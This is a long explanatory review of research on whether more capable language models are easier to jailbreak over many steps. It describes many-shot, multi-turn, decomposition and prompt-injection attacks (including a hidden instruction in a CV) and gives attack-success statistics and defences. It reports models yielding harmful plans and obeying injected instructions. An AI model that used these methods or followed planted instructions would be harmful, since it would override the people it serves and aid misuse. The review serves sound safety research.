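# Do more capable AI models become easier to manipulate over many steps?

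## What does the question mean, and how is it measured?

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Companies build chat assistants and software agents on such models. Much of what a model learns could also help someone run a fraud or break into a computer, so developers train their models to refuse certain requests. Some people try to get around these refusals. Their methods range from a single reworded question to attacks that work over many steps, such as a very long prompt, a conversation that drifts, or a task handed over in pieces. The multi-step attacks depend on abilities that developers keep improving, such as learning from examples and finishing long tasks. More capable models might therefore be easier to manipulate, but they may also be better at detecting an attacker's intent.

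### Safety training, refusal and jailbreaks

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method of safety training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains the model on those ratings. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to resist them. Both methods teach the model to refuse harmful requests. They mostly leave its dangerous knowledge in place and change when the model will use it.

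A jailbreak is an attempt to get around a model's refusal. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines it as submitting a modified version of a forbidden request to get an on-topic answer to the original. The paper sorts the outcomes of its attacks into refusals, on-topic answers and "unclear", which covers cases where the model misunderstood the modified request or answered something else. An attack can therefore fail without a refusal because the model does not understand it.

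The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by over 100 experts, lists well-known jailbreak techniques, including writing the request in cipher, priming the model with examples of bad answers, and splitting a task into harmless parts. Many leading models now resist most of these techniques, according to the report, but attackers keep finding new ones. Results from 2023 or 2024 are therefore more useful for understanding how these attacks work than for judging any current product.

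### Four attacks, and what the target sees in each

The model under attack is the target; the attacker may be a person or another model.

A many-shot attack puts everything into a single prompt. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a prompt filled with invented dialogues in which an assistant readily answers harmful questions, followed by the real request. The attack failed with only a handful of dialogues, and the researchers tested up to 256. Prompts that long became possible only when context windows grew. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at one time, went from about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models by April 2024. The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to its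 weights (the internal numbers set during training).

In an incremental attack, the attacker spreads a harmful request over several turns of a conversation, and each message looks more or less harmless alone. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* that the target then has to assess the messages together to see what the user really wants. By the last turn the target has all the evidence, but it arrived in pieces, and the conversation also includes the target's own earlier replies.

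In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into subtasks that each look innocent, sends them to the target as separate requests, and combines the results. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) stress in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that, unlike the turns of a conversation, their subtasks do not need to share a history, so an attacker can spread them over separate sessions, accounts or even different models. To check that the subtasks looked innocent, they showed each one on its own to three models built to detect harmful content, and all three labelled roughly 97% of the subtasks benign. They also cite a real espionage campaign in November 2025 whose operators broke a cyberattack into phases and subtasks for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

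In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads, so the person using the model may be innocent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it. The trick can work because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data; it predicts the next token from all the text it has. Approving a CV is not harmful in itself. The harm comes from the model following the candidate's instruction instead of the recruiter's, so training a model to refuse dangerous topics does not directly address the problem.

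### Two hypotheses about capability

According to the main hypothesis, each attack works only if the target model has a particular skill, so improving that skill may also make the attack more effective. The many-shot attack relies on in-context learning, the incremental attack on following a conversation, prompt injection on obeying instructions, and decomposition on completing the subtasks. A weak model would be safe from such attacks because it lacks the skills they require.

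Gibbs and colleagues offer some direct evidence for the first half of this argument. They replaced the harmful words in a request with harmless ones, gave the model the key to this code over several turns, and judged by hand whether it had understood. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 understood 47.8% of these multi-turn attacks, and the 70-billion-parameter version understood 87.0%. Among Anthropic's Claude 3 models, Haiku, the smallest, understood 43.5% and Opus, the largest, understood 87.1%. Averaged over all eight models tested, the multi-turn attacks worked 24.1% of the time, and 36.1% when the model had understood. However, the researchers labelled only 382 cases, fewer than 50 per model on average, and they counted every refusal as a sign of understanding, which inflates the understanding scores of models that refuse a lot. The test also partly measured how well the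 models could decipher the code.

Wei and colleagues give a more general reason why more capable models might be easier to manipulate. A model learns most of its abilities from a large and varied body of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range. When a prompt draws on abilities that safety training didn't cover, the model can respond without safety considerations. The researchers call this mismatched generalisation. They warn that scaling up may make it worse if developers don't extend safety training to match, since a larger model has more abilities to cover. They also describe competing objectives, where an attack forces the model to choose between following instructions and staying safe. They argue that scaling up does not remove this conflict, because it comes from what developers train the model to do.

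The rival hypothesis is that the same skills make a model harder to manipulate. A model that follows a conversation well can see where it is heading, and one that understands instructions well can better apply its developer's rules, including a rule to ignore any commands inside a document. Gibbs and colleagues have evidence for this side too. They set a second model to read the whole conversation and block attacks. When that guard was GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, 17.5% of the multi-turn attacks got through. When it was the more capable GPT-4, none did, and false alarms on entirely harmless coded requests fell from 6.4% to 2.1%. A ready-made filter called NeMo Guardrails, running on GPT-4, also stopped every attack, but it flagged 96.1% of the harmless requests, which suggests it was reacting to anything in code more than recognizing intent. A guard model also has an easier job than a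 target, since it only has to classify and doesn't have to please a user.

Both hypotheses can be true at once. Better comprehension may make an attack both more effective and easier to detect. The outcome then depends on which effect grows faster and on how the developer has trained the model to respond to what it recognises. This balance may differ between attacks. In an incremental attack, the target model receives evidence of the attacker's intent that it could recognise with good comprehension. In a decomposition attack, most of that evidence never reaches the target, so better judgement does little to prevent the attack, while greater skill at the subtasks still helps the attacker.

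Earlier research, reviewed in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), did not settle the question. Some of this work found that larger models were generally harder to attack, though in one case it tested only three model sizes. Other work found inverse scaling, in which performance on a task gets worse as models get larger.

### What "more capable" stands for

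No study measures capability directly. The simplest stand-in is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which ranges from millions to many billions. Another is training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, which grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. Models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ greatly in training compute. Howe and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of models made for research, and Qwen2.5, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, so a Qwen2.5 model has seen about 60 times as much text as a Pythia model of the same size.

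Outsiders often do not know the size of commercial models, so researchers judge capability by results instead. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) related attack success to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Gibbs and colleagues ranked models by ratings based on people's votes between competing answers, but conceded that such ratings are not completely reliable. Other studies use product tier and generation, assuming that newer or more expensive models are more capable. Tier and generation do not fully determine capability, however, because many current models can reason at length before they answer. The same model with the same weights scores higher when it has more room to reason, so capability can rise while size stays fixed.

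Whichever measure a study uses, the effect of capability is hard to isolate because models from different developers also differ in other ways, above all in their safety training. The *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models. The overall attack success rate was 18.4% against Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but more than three times as high, at 62.0%, against a model of almost the same size (7 billion parameters) from the French company Mistral. The rate for a smaller Llama with 3 billion parameters was 30.8%. Across all seven models, attacks tended to succeed less often against larger models, but with so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about 12% of the time.

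Comparing differently sized models from one developer and generation, known as a within-family comparison, removes much of this noise because the models usually share most of their training data and methods. This makes it the better test of the effect of size, though an imperfect one, since developers can still treat the sizes differently and often do not publish the details. Howe and colleagues note, for example, that Qwen2.5's training is less transparent than Pythia's. The comparison also needs more than two sizes, because vulnerability can peak in the middle of the range. *JailBound* (2026) found that the most vulnerable Qwen2.5 model had 14 billion parameters, with lower attack success rates for both smaller and larger models. Vulnerability also peaked at 9 billion parameters in Qwen3.5 and at 12 billion in Google's Gemma. A researcher who tested only the lower half of any of these ranges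 would have concluded that size makes models more vulnerable, while one who tested only the upper half would have concluded the opposite.

### Attack success as compliance times competence

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, on which a judge (a person or, more often, another model) decides that the attack worked. The rate depends heavily on whether a study counts attempts or goals. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) explains that a common version counts a goal as reached if any one of several responses passes. If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so an attack that works 1% of the time reaches about 60% of its goals when it has 90 tries at each. Bengio and colleagues report that prompt injections against major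 models succeed about half the time when the attacker has ten attempts, which would correspond to roughly 7% per attempt if the attempts were independent. This conversion is only rough because real attackers learn from their failures.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. It scored 96.0% with a judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, and 2.7% with one that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. When the researchers read the 50 final responses from one target, they found that 31 had just translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but gives the attacker nothing useful.

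Such cases show why success has two parts. Compliance means that the target goes along with the request instead of refusing. Competence means that it can carry out the request once it complies. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built their scoring method on this distinction: a response gets zero if it is a refusal, and otherwise a score for how specific and convincing it is. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) likewise separates the rate at which an attack gets any answer at all from the rate at which those answers are correct. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attempts that produce something usable:

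**attack success = compliance × competence**

Suppose a small model complies with 60% of harmful requests under attack and can carry out 20% of those, so the attack succeeds 12% of the time. A large model complies with only 30% but can carry out 90% of those, so the attack succeeds 27% of the time. The attack succeeds more than twice as often on the large model, even though that model complies half as often. To bring the success rate down to 12%, the large model's developer would have to cut compliance to about 13%.

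The large model would look safer in a study that counts non-refusals and more dangerous in one that counts usable harmful output. Both results would be correct, because the studies measure different things. Non-refusals are the better measure for the narrow question of whether capable models give in more easily, while usable harmful output matters for how much damage an attacker can do.

Competence here means how well a model performs under attack, which can be well below its normal performance because an elaborate jailbreak interferes with the task. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, measured this loss with 28 jailbreaks and five sets of test questions, mostly on biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model in the study, lost on average 33.1% of its normal performance. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable,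 lost 7.7% when set to think as long as it could. The stronger model is therefore more capable to begin with and also keeps more of its capability under attack. The experiment does not show how often either model would agree to a harmful request.

Howe and colleagues tried to remove competence from the comparison. On tasks such as spotting spam, they counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the message correctly before the attack and got it wrong afterwards. For harmful questions, they included only those the model had refused before the attack. This prevents them from mistaking a weak model's ordinary errors for successful attacks, but it also means that the success rates for different models rest on different sets of questions. Without an attack, the smallest Qwen2.5 model refused only about 56% of the harmful questions, while the largest one they tested refused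 98%.

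## Do larger models pick up a harmful pattern from a long prompt faster?

The many-shot attack depends mainly on one skill, in-context learning, and an attacker can strengthen the attack by adding examples to the prompt. This makes it a good first test of the idea that an attacker can turn a model's own skills against it. Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic, whose study made the attack widely known, claimed that larger models are more vulnerable to it.

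### The original experiments

The researchers attacked five models: Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. They used three tasks, in which the assistant in the invented dialogues either answered harmful questions, gave malevolent answers to a yes-or-no personality test, or insulted people who had asked harmless questions.

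The harmful questions fell into four categories of 512 each. The attack success rate was the share of questions that Claude 2.0 answered harmfully. Claude 2.0 was also prompted to identify which answers were refusals, and its classifications matched human labels about 98% of the time.

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
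| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The judge looked for refusals, so these figures measure whether the models complied and are little guide to how competent their answers were. Anthropic reports that the attack fails with 5 examples and works consistently with 256. "Consistently" overstates the results for the harmful questions, but it is accurate for the other two tasks. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than 90% of the time after 256 examples, and all five models gave psychopathic answers almost every time with more than 128 examples.

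The researchers studied the effect of size by comparing models from the Claude 2.0 family, which they labelled from "tiny" to "huge" without giving parameter counts. They calculated the probability that each model assigned to a particular harmful answer instead of relying on a success rate, because a model that gives a harmful answer once in ten thousand attempts and one that does so once in a million will probably both have a success rate of zero on a few hundred questions. They reported the negative logarithm of that probability, which is zero for an answer that is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. It is about 4.6 for a probability of 1% and 9.2 for a probability of 0.01%.

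### A power law for the number of examples

As the researchers added examples, this number fell along a regular curve:

**−E[log P(harmful answer after *n* examples)] = *C* · *n*^(−*α*) + *K***

E stands for an average over many questions. *C* sets the height at which the curve starts, *α* sets how fast it falls, and *K* is a floor that it approaches but never crosses. This kind of curve is called a power law. If *K* is zero, it is a straight line with steepness *α* when both axes are logarithmic. A model with a larger *α* needs fewer additional examples to make the same progress towards the harmful answer.

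Larger Claude models tended to have a larger *α*, so by this measure they picked up the harmful pattern faster. Anthropic concluded that larger models might be even more susceptible to the attack.

An example with made-up values shows how much *α* matters. If *K* is zero, an attacker has to multiply the number of examples by 2^(1/*α*) to halve the quantity on the left. For a slow learner with an *α* of 0.2, that means 2^5, or 32, times as many examples. For a fast learner with an *α* of 0.4, it means 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times as many.

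Halving the negative logarithm of a probability means taking the probability's square root, so 0.01% becomes 1% and then 10%. Suppose both models give the harmful answer 0.01% of the time after 8 examples. The slow learner reaches 1% after 256 examples and 10% after 8,192. The fast learner reaches 1% after about 45 and 10% after 256. A prompt with a few hundred examples would rarely work on the slow learner but would be a real threat to the fast one, even though the two models looked equally safe when the prompt was short.

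### Why safety training delayed the attack without stopping it

Anthropic also measured the curve at several points during ordinary safety training, both while the models learned from examples of good answers and during reinforcement learning. Training raised *C*, so a harmful answer became much less likely when the prompt contained few or no examples. But it did not reduce *α*, so each doubling of the number of examples in the prompt still brought the model closer to the harmful answer by the same proportion.

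The researchers then tried adversarial training aimed at this attack. They trained a model on many-shot prompts with up to ten harmful examples, each followed by a proper answer, and tested it on prompts with up to 30. They also tried reinforcement learning on similar prompts, using a smaller Claude 2.0 model. Both methods again raised *C* and left *α* roughly unchanged.

Raising *C* protects a fast learner less than a slow one. If training doubles *C*, the attacker has to halve the quantity again to get back to the old probability, and this takes the same 2^(1/*α*) times as many examples. An attack that needed 8 examples before the training now needs 256 on the slow learner but only about 45 on the fast one. To raise the number to 256 for the fast learner too, the developer would have to raise *C* fourfold. A large model may therefore need more safety training to be as safe as a small one,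 unless it also gains more from each round of training.

A developer could try to raise *C* until the attack needs more examples than the context window can hold. Anthropic's researchers thought this might be enough for models with a limited window. But context windows have grown, and they also found that combining the attack with another jailbreak made it work with shorter prompts. They concluded that a lasting solution would have to bring *α* close to zero or raise the floor *K*.

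### Is this just ordinary in-context learning?

If the attack works through the same mechanism that lets a model learn a useful task from examples, the vulnerability will be hard to remove without making the model less useful. Anthropic looked for evidence of a shared mechanism by giving the model underlying Claude 2.0, before its assistant training, growing numbers of examples from six harmless sets of questions, including trivia, logic and common sense. The probability of the right answer followed a power law, as it had for the attack. The researchers also analyzed a simplified mathematical model of a network that averages information over all the examples in its prompt. The gap between the network's success rate and its final level shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples, which is also a power law.

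This is decent but indirect evidence. Two processes can follow curves of the same shape for different reasons, and the researchers say only that the mechanisms appear to be related.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, start from a theory of what the model is doing. In their account, a model treats its prompt as evidence about what kind of text it is continuing. In the simplest case there are two kinds: texts in which the assistant answers harmful questions, and texts in which it refuses. Before it has seen any examples, the model gives the harmful kind a low probability, called the prior. Each example of a harmful answer then multiplies the odds in favour of the harmful kind by some factor *r*:

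**odds after *n* examples = prior odds × *r*^*n***

The factor *r* simplifies the paper's formula. It combines how much better the harmful kind of text predicts each example with how efficiently the model uses the examples.

As an illustration, if the prior odds are one to a million and each example doubles them, the model reaches even odds after about 20 examples. If safety training lowers the prior odds to one to a billion, it takes about 30. For a faster learner, whose odds quadruple with each example, the numbers are about 10 and 15. The attacker therefore needs ten extra examples to overcome the training in the slower learner and five in the faster one. Under the Bayesian account, as under the power law, faster learners get less protection from a given amount of training.

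The two formulas give different predictions of how much protection safety training can provide. Under the power law, doubling *C* multiplies the number of examples that an attacker needs. Under the Bayesian formula, lowering the prior by a given factor only adds a fixed number of examples, so it is much harder for a developer to make the attack require more examples than fit in the context window. The data do not show which formula is right. Arora and colleagues fitted these two formulas and two others to seven models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average errors were all between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

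They do confirm Anthropic's result about safety training on a different model. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its training as an assistant, and found that the training lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but that the model still adopted the harmful pattern after enough examples. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) applies the same theory to models that handle more than text. In every model tested, the attack succeeded more often as the number and share of harmful examples rose, and harmless examples made it less effective.

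Arora and colleagues' evidence on the effect of size comes only from toy models, the largest of which had 114 million parameters. They trained these models on artificial text from five sources, then trained them further on just one source as a stand-in for safety training. Larger models needed more of this extra training before their prior shifted to the favoured source. Size might therefore matter because a large model may be slower to give up its old prior, whether or not it learns faster from a prompt. A developer can respond by training for longer. Nobody knows whether the result holds for models thousands of times larger.

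### Does the size effect hold elsewhere?

Anthropic says only that the attack is "often" more effective on larger models, and the evidence comes from one company's models from 2023. The comparison also uses probabilities, which do not translate directly into successful attacks.

An appendix to the Anthropic study further weakens the claim. The researchers gave an older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters, examples from TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt people into false answers, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Larger models did better from the start but did not learn faster from the examples. The best-fitting formula had separate terms for the number of examples and model size, with the same exponent for every model. This formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions, so the link between size and learning speed seems to depend on the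 task. Perhaps greater size speeds up learning a personality more than learning arithmetic, but the study does not explain the difference.

The best test outside Anthropic is by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, who used prompts of up to 128,000 tokens on Qwen2.5 and Llama models. They chose 50 harmful questions that models refused when asked directly, and measured the share that each target answered under attack. GPT-4o was the judge. With a neutral instruction and 512 harmful examples, the results for the two families went in opposite directions:

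| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 72 billion parameters) | 92% | 22% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) | 0% | 0% | 78% |

The Llama results support Anthropic's claim, but the Qwen results contradict it. The Qwen trend may not hold over the whole range, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model levelled off at about 40%. The two families differ in safety training, and neither developer has fully disclosed its methods, so it is hard to say why the results diverge.

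Kim and colleagues' results also give reason to doubt that these very long prompts work only by teaching a pattern. In some of their tests, they also told the model to play an unrestricted role. With that instruction, the 70-billion-parameter Llama answered 49% of the questions after 2 harmful examples, none after 16, and 88% after 512. Under a power law with a positive *α*, harmful answers can only become more likely as examples are added, so the power law cannot explain the drop from 49% to zero.

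They then filled the whole window with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones, which succeeded against the same Llama model 88%, 85% and 80% of the time, respectively. Using sixteen times as many examples did not raise the success rate, which suggests that prompt length mattered more than the number of examples. On several Llama models, harmless dialogues or meaningless filler worked about as well as harmful examples, or better. These prompts also included the role-playing instruction, so the filler did not overcome the safety training on its own. But the results suggest that a model's refusals become less reliable in very long prompts for reasons largely unrelated to learning from examples. If so, a large model that fails at 128,000 tokens has not necessarily learned the harmful pattern faster than a small one.

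Probabilities can also be a misleading measure of the danger. As Kim and colleagues added examples, Llama 3.1 8B assigned a steadily higher probability to the harmful answers, yet the attack success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. A model can learn the format and style of the examples, which makes any answer in that style more likely, and still refuse. This is less of a problem for yes-or-no questions, which have little style to learn. For longer answers, a larger *α* may partly mean that the model is better at picking up style.

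Related attacks also give mixed results. In *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025), the attack needed fewer examples on larger models, but these models tended to refuse when a prompt contained too many. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which used simulated earlier conversations, the larger models in OpenAI's gpt-oss family were more robust.

### Defences since 2024

Anthropic tried two defences that change only the prompt. Putting 20 examples of refusals before a 205-example attack lowered its success rate on deception questions from 61% to 54%. Putting a warning before and after the attack instead lowered it to 2%. Anthropic did not test whether the warning also made the model less helpful on ordinary requests.

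In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tried adversarial training again and got a better result than Anthropic had. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper answer. They also tested having the company that hosts the model remove the special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, so that the attacker has to invent substitutes.

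After the training, lengthening the attack raised the likelihood of a harmful answer much less, and on some sets of questions not at all. On three sets of harmful questions, one judge found that the original model responded appropriately to 56%, 71% and 79% of the longest attacks, and the trained model to between 96% and 99%. On the insult task, appropriate responses rose from 4% to 100%. The trained model could learn a harmless task from examples as well as before, so suppressing the harmful pattern did not require weakening in-context learning in general.

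Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where Anthropic had not because their training data included attacks with invented markers. Their training attacks were also longer, with up to 65 examples instead of 10. But they tested only one small model, with prompts of up to 8,192 tokens. They extrapolate that the attack might start working again on one set of questions at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which fits easily into a modern context window.

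The clean-up step worked well even without the training. The original model responded appropriately to at least 99% of the harmful questions once the attacker had to use invented markers, though it still produced many insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect the step worked partly because the model was too weak to understand the new markers. A larger model would probably understand them better, so this defence may work less well as models improve, making them easier to attack, though nobody appears to have measured this.

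Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, found a cheaper defence. They add one fixed example of a harmful request and a refusal to the end of every prompt, after the user's question. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, many-shot success rates fell as follows:

| Target | No defence | With one refusal example |
|---|---|---|
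| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The defence barely changed how often Llama refused harmless requests. Its effectiveness depended almost entirely on the refusal's position in the prompt. Placing the refusal at the start lowered the attack's success rate against Llama only to 58.0%, and placing it in the middle lowered the rate to 42.5%. The simple Bayesian account does not predict this. It gives every example the same weight wherever it appears, so one refusal should not outweigh dozens of harmful answers. Chen and colleagues argue that each example acts like a small step of extra training, and that a refusal produces an unusually large step back towards safe behaviour. The model may also give more weight to whatever comes last in the prompt, which would help explain why Anthropic's 20 refusals did so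 little at the start.

Comparisons of model size are of much use only within one study, because results for the same undefended model vary widely between studies. Llama 3.1 8B answered none of the questions after 512 examples in Kim and colleagues' neutral test. It failed on 44% of one of Ackerman and Panickssery's question sets after 48 examples, and on 63.5% of the requests in Chen and colleagues' main test. The studies used different questions, examples and judges. Kim and colleagues had also removed every question that their models would answer without an attack, which makes a low rate more likely. The differences between these results are as large as any effect of size that the studies report.

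Chen and colleagues provide such a comparison for some larger models, although the models come from different developers. Attacks succeeded about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 examples, they succeeded 10.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3. All four models were far more resistant than the two small open models. The success rates against Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 still rose as the prompt grew longer, so their developers had weakened the many-shot effect without removing it. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and the companies have since released much more capable ones, for which comparable many-shot results are hard to find.

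These four models were better at in-context learning than the others in the study, yet they were not the easiest targets. Their developers' safety training seems to have outweighed any advantage that skill gave the attacker. The training protected them less well against other attacks. On the same HarmBench requests, a conversation that escalated gradually succeeded 46.0% of the time against GPT-4o and 57.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

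## Does following a conversation better make a model easier to lead step by step?

The many-shot attack exploits a model's skill at copying a pattern. An incremental attack instead relies on the model following a story over several messages, including who is speaking and what they seem to want. Larger models are usually better at this too. *Red Queen* (2024), by Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence that this skill makes them easier to manipulate.

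### Ten models and a hidden purpose

In a Red Queen conversation, the user hides a harmful purpose by claiming to be trying to stop someone else from causing harm. The researchers combined 40 versions of this story with 1,400 harmful actions to make 56,000 test cases. Some versions put everything the user says into one message, and others spread it over three, four or five turns. The researchers prepared the conversations in advance, so the model being tested wrote only the final reply.

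The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which that reply contained a plan that could help someone commit the crime. Llama 3 70B judged the replies, and its judgments matched human labels on 96 of 100 sample replies. Four judging methods from earlier work missed between 39% and 100% of the harmful replies in the sample, partly because the target models often attached a warning to a harmful plan.

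| Target | Direct request | Story in one message | Story over three turns | Average over three, four and five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 10.9% | 21.3% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2 72B | 1.3% | 29.6% | 38.3% | 49.2% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.6% | 10.5% | 29.6% | 31.1% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 23.0% | 36.6% | 28.0% | 39.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.8% | 36.8% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.9% | 20.4% | 52.4% | 68.3% |
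| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% | 26.7% | 37.6% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.4% | 23.8% | 52.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.6% | 49.1% | 30.6% | 44.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.6% | 64.7% | 87.6% | 82.1% |

The last column shows that the larger model was more vulnerable to the multi-turn attack in all five pairs. If size made no difference, this would happen only about 3% of the time. The gaps range from 9 percentage points for Mixtral to 49 for Llama 3. The Mixtral gap may have little to do with conversation, because the larger Mixtral already answered 23% of the harmful requests when the researchers asked directly.

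### What changed when the story came in turns

The one-message version contains everything the user says in the three-turn version, so comparing the two shows how much the conversational format matters.

Splitting the story across three turns instead of sending it in one message raised the success rate on Llama 3 70B from 20.4% to 52.4%, but lowered it on the 8B model from 36.8% to 13.4%. The larger model was therefore harder to attack than the smaller one with a single message, but easier with three turns. The reversal was milder in Llama 3.1, where the 405B model was slightly safer than the 70B model with one message but clearly less safe with three turns.

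In every pair except Mixtral, four of the five, switching from one message to three turns helped the attacker more against the larger model. This is better evidence for the conversation-tracking hypothesis than the headline rates, because each model serves as its own control. If a model has lax safety training or contains a lot of information about crime, that should affect both versions of the attack. The control is imperfect because the three-turn version also includes cooperative assistant replies, which the one-message version lacks, and a large model may be better at staying in character with them.

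The researchers also tested whether extra turns alone make a model more likely to comply. They put a few exchanges with no hidden purpose before the harmful request. This changed the success rate by between −9.8 and +5.8 points, and hardly at all for most models. Longer stories didn't always work better. Five turns was the most effective format on six of the ten models, but on Llama 3.1 405B the success rate fell from 52.8% with three turns to 46.7% with five.

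### Do small models lose the thread?

Jiang and colleagues think that large models understand the scenario and accept it, while small models have trouble following it. They also point out that large models are better at planning, which makes their harmful plans more useful. When they read the replies, they found that Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B sometimes misunderstood the scenario and wrote meaningless plans. When an attack failed, the target often wrote a harmless plan that fitted the scenario instead of refusing. For example, it wrote a lesson plan when the user claimed to be a teacher.

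If this is right, much of the size effect comes from differences in competence. A small model that complies but produces nonsense counts as a failed attack, just like a large model that recognizes the trick and refuses. The study doesn't report the two outcomes separately, so we can't tell how much less often the large models refused. But a lack of criminal knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 8B often had the knowledge it needed. It produced a harmful plan in 36.8% of cases when the story came in one message.

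Gibbs and colleagues tested comprehension more directly by delivering identical coded requests in one message and over several turns. Spreading the requests over several turns lowered the share that Llama 3 8B understood by about 20 percentage points, but lowered the 70B model's share by only 6.5. The difference between the weakest and strongest models was smaller for Claude 3. Haiku's share fell by 8.7 points and Opus's by 6.4, while Sonnet, the middle model, understood more of the requests in the multi-turn versions. With so few labelled cases per model, only the Llama difference is large enough to take seriously.

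Studies of harmless tasks show that large models lose track of conversations too. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as programming into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. Performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models, and every model got worse, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest available. The models' performance in their best runs fell only a little, but the gap between their best and worst runs, which the paper calls unreliability, grew sharply. More able models were more reliable when given complete instructions, but all the models were very unreliable in conversation.

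The main cause seems to be that models guess too early. They fill in missing details, propose a solution, and then hold on to it when new information arrives. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that performance on mathematics partly recovered when the researchers deleted the model's earlier replies from the conversation. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) greatly improved performance by having another component rewrite the user's scattered messages as one clear instruction. They argue that the failure was due to the interaction rather than to a lack of ability. These findings apply only partly to Red Queen, whose targets saw a finished conversation and so had no chance to guess early.

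The evidence on whether size helps a model keep track is mixed:

- *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether assistants that handle images and text could still use earlier evidence as a conversation grew. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the degradation score was 98.1% for the 4-billion-parameter model, 74.2% for the 8-billion one and 43.1% for the 30-billion one. But a 20-billion-parameter model from another family scored 100%.
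- *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used follow-up questions from real patients. GPT-5's score fell by 16.2 points after the first question, and the weaker GPT-4o's by only 8.0.
- *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) compared five models and found that the ranking on complete instructions did not match the ranking by how much performance fell in conversation.
- *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied models that look up documents before answering. Most lost accuracy over several turns, but at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

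A step-by-step attack depends on how much the target still understands at the end, and a strong model can lose more than a weak one and still understand more. GPT-5's score fell to 59.0, which was still slightly above GPT-4o's 58.2 on the first question. Nearly all models, not just small ones, lose track of some of the conversation, but large models usually still understand enough to carry out the request.

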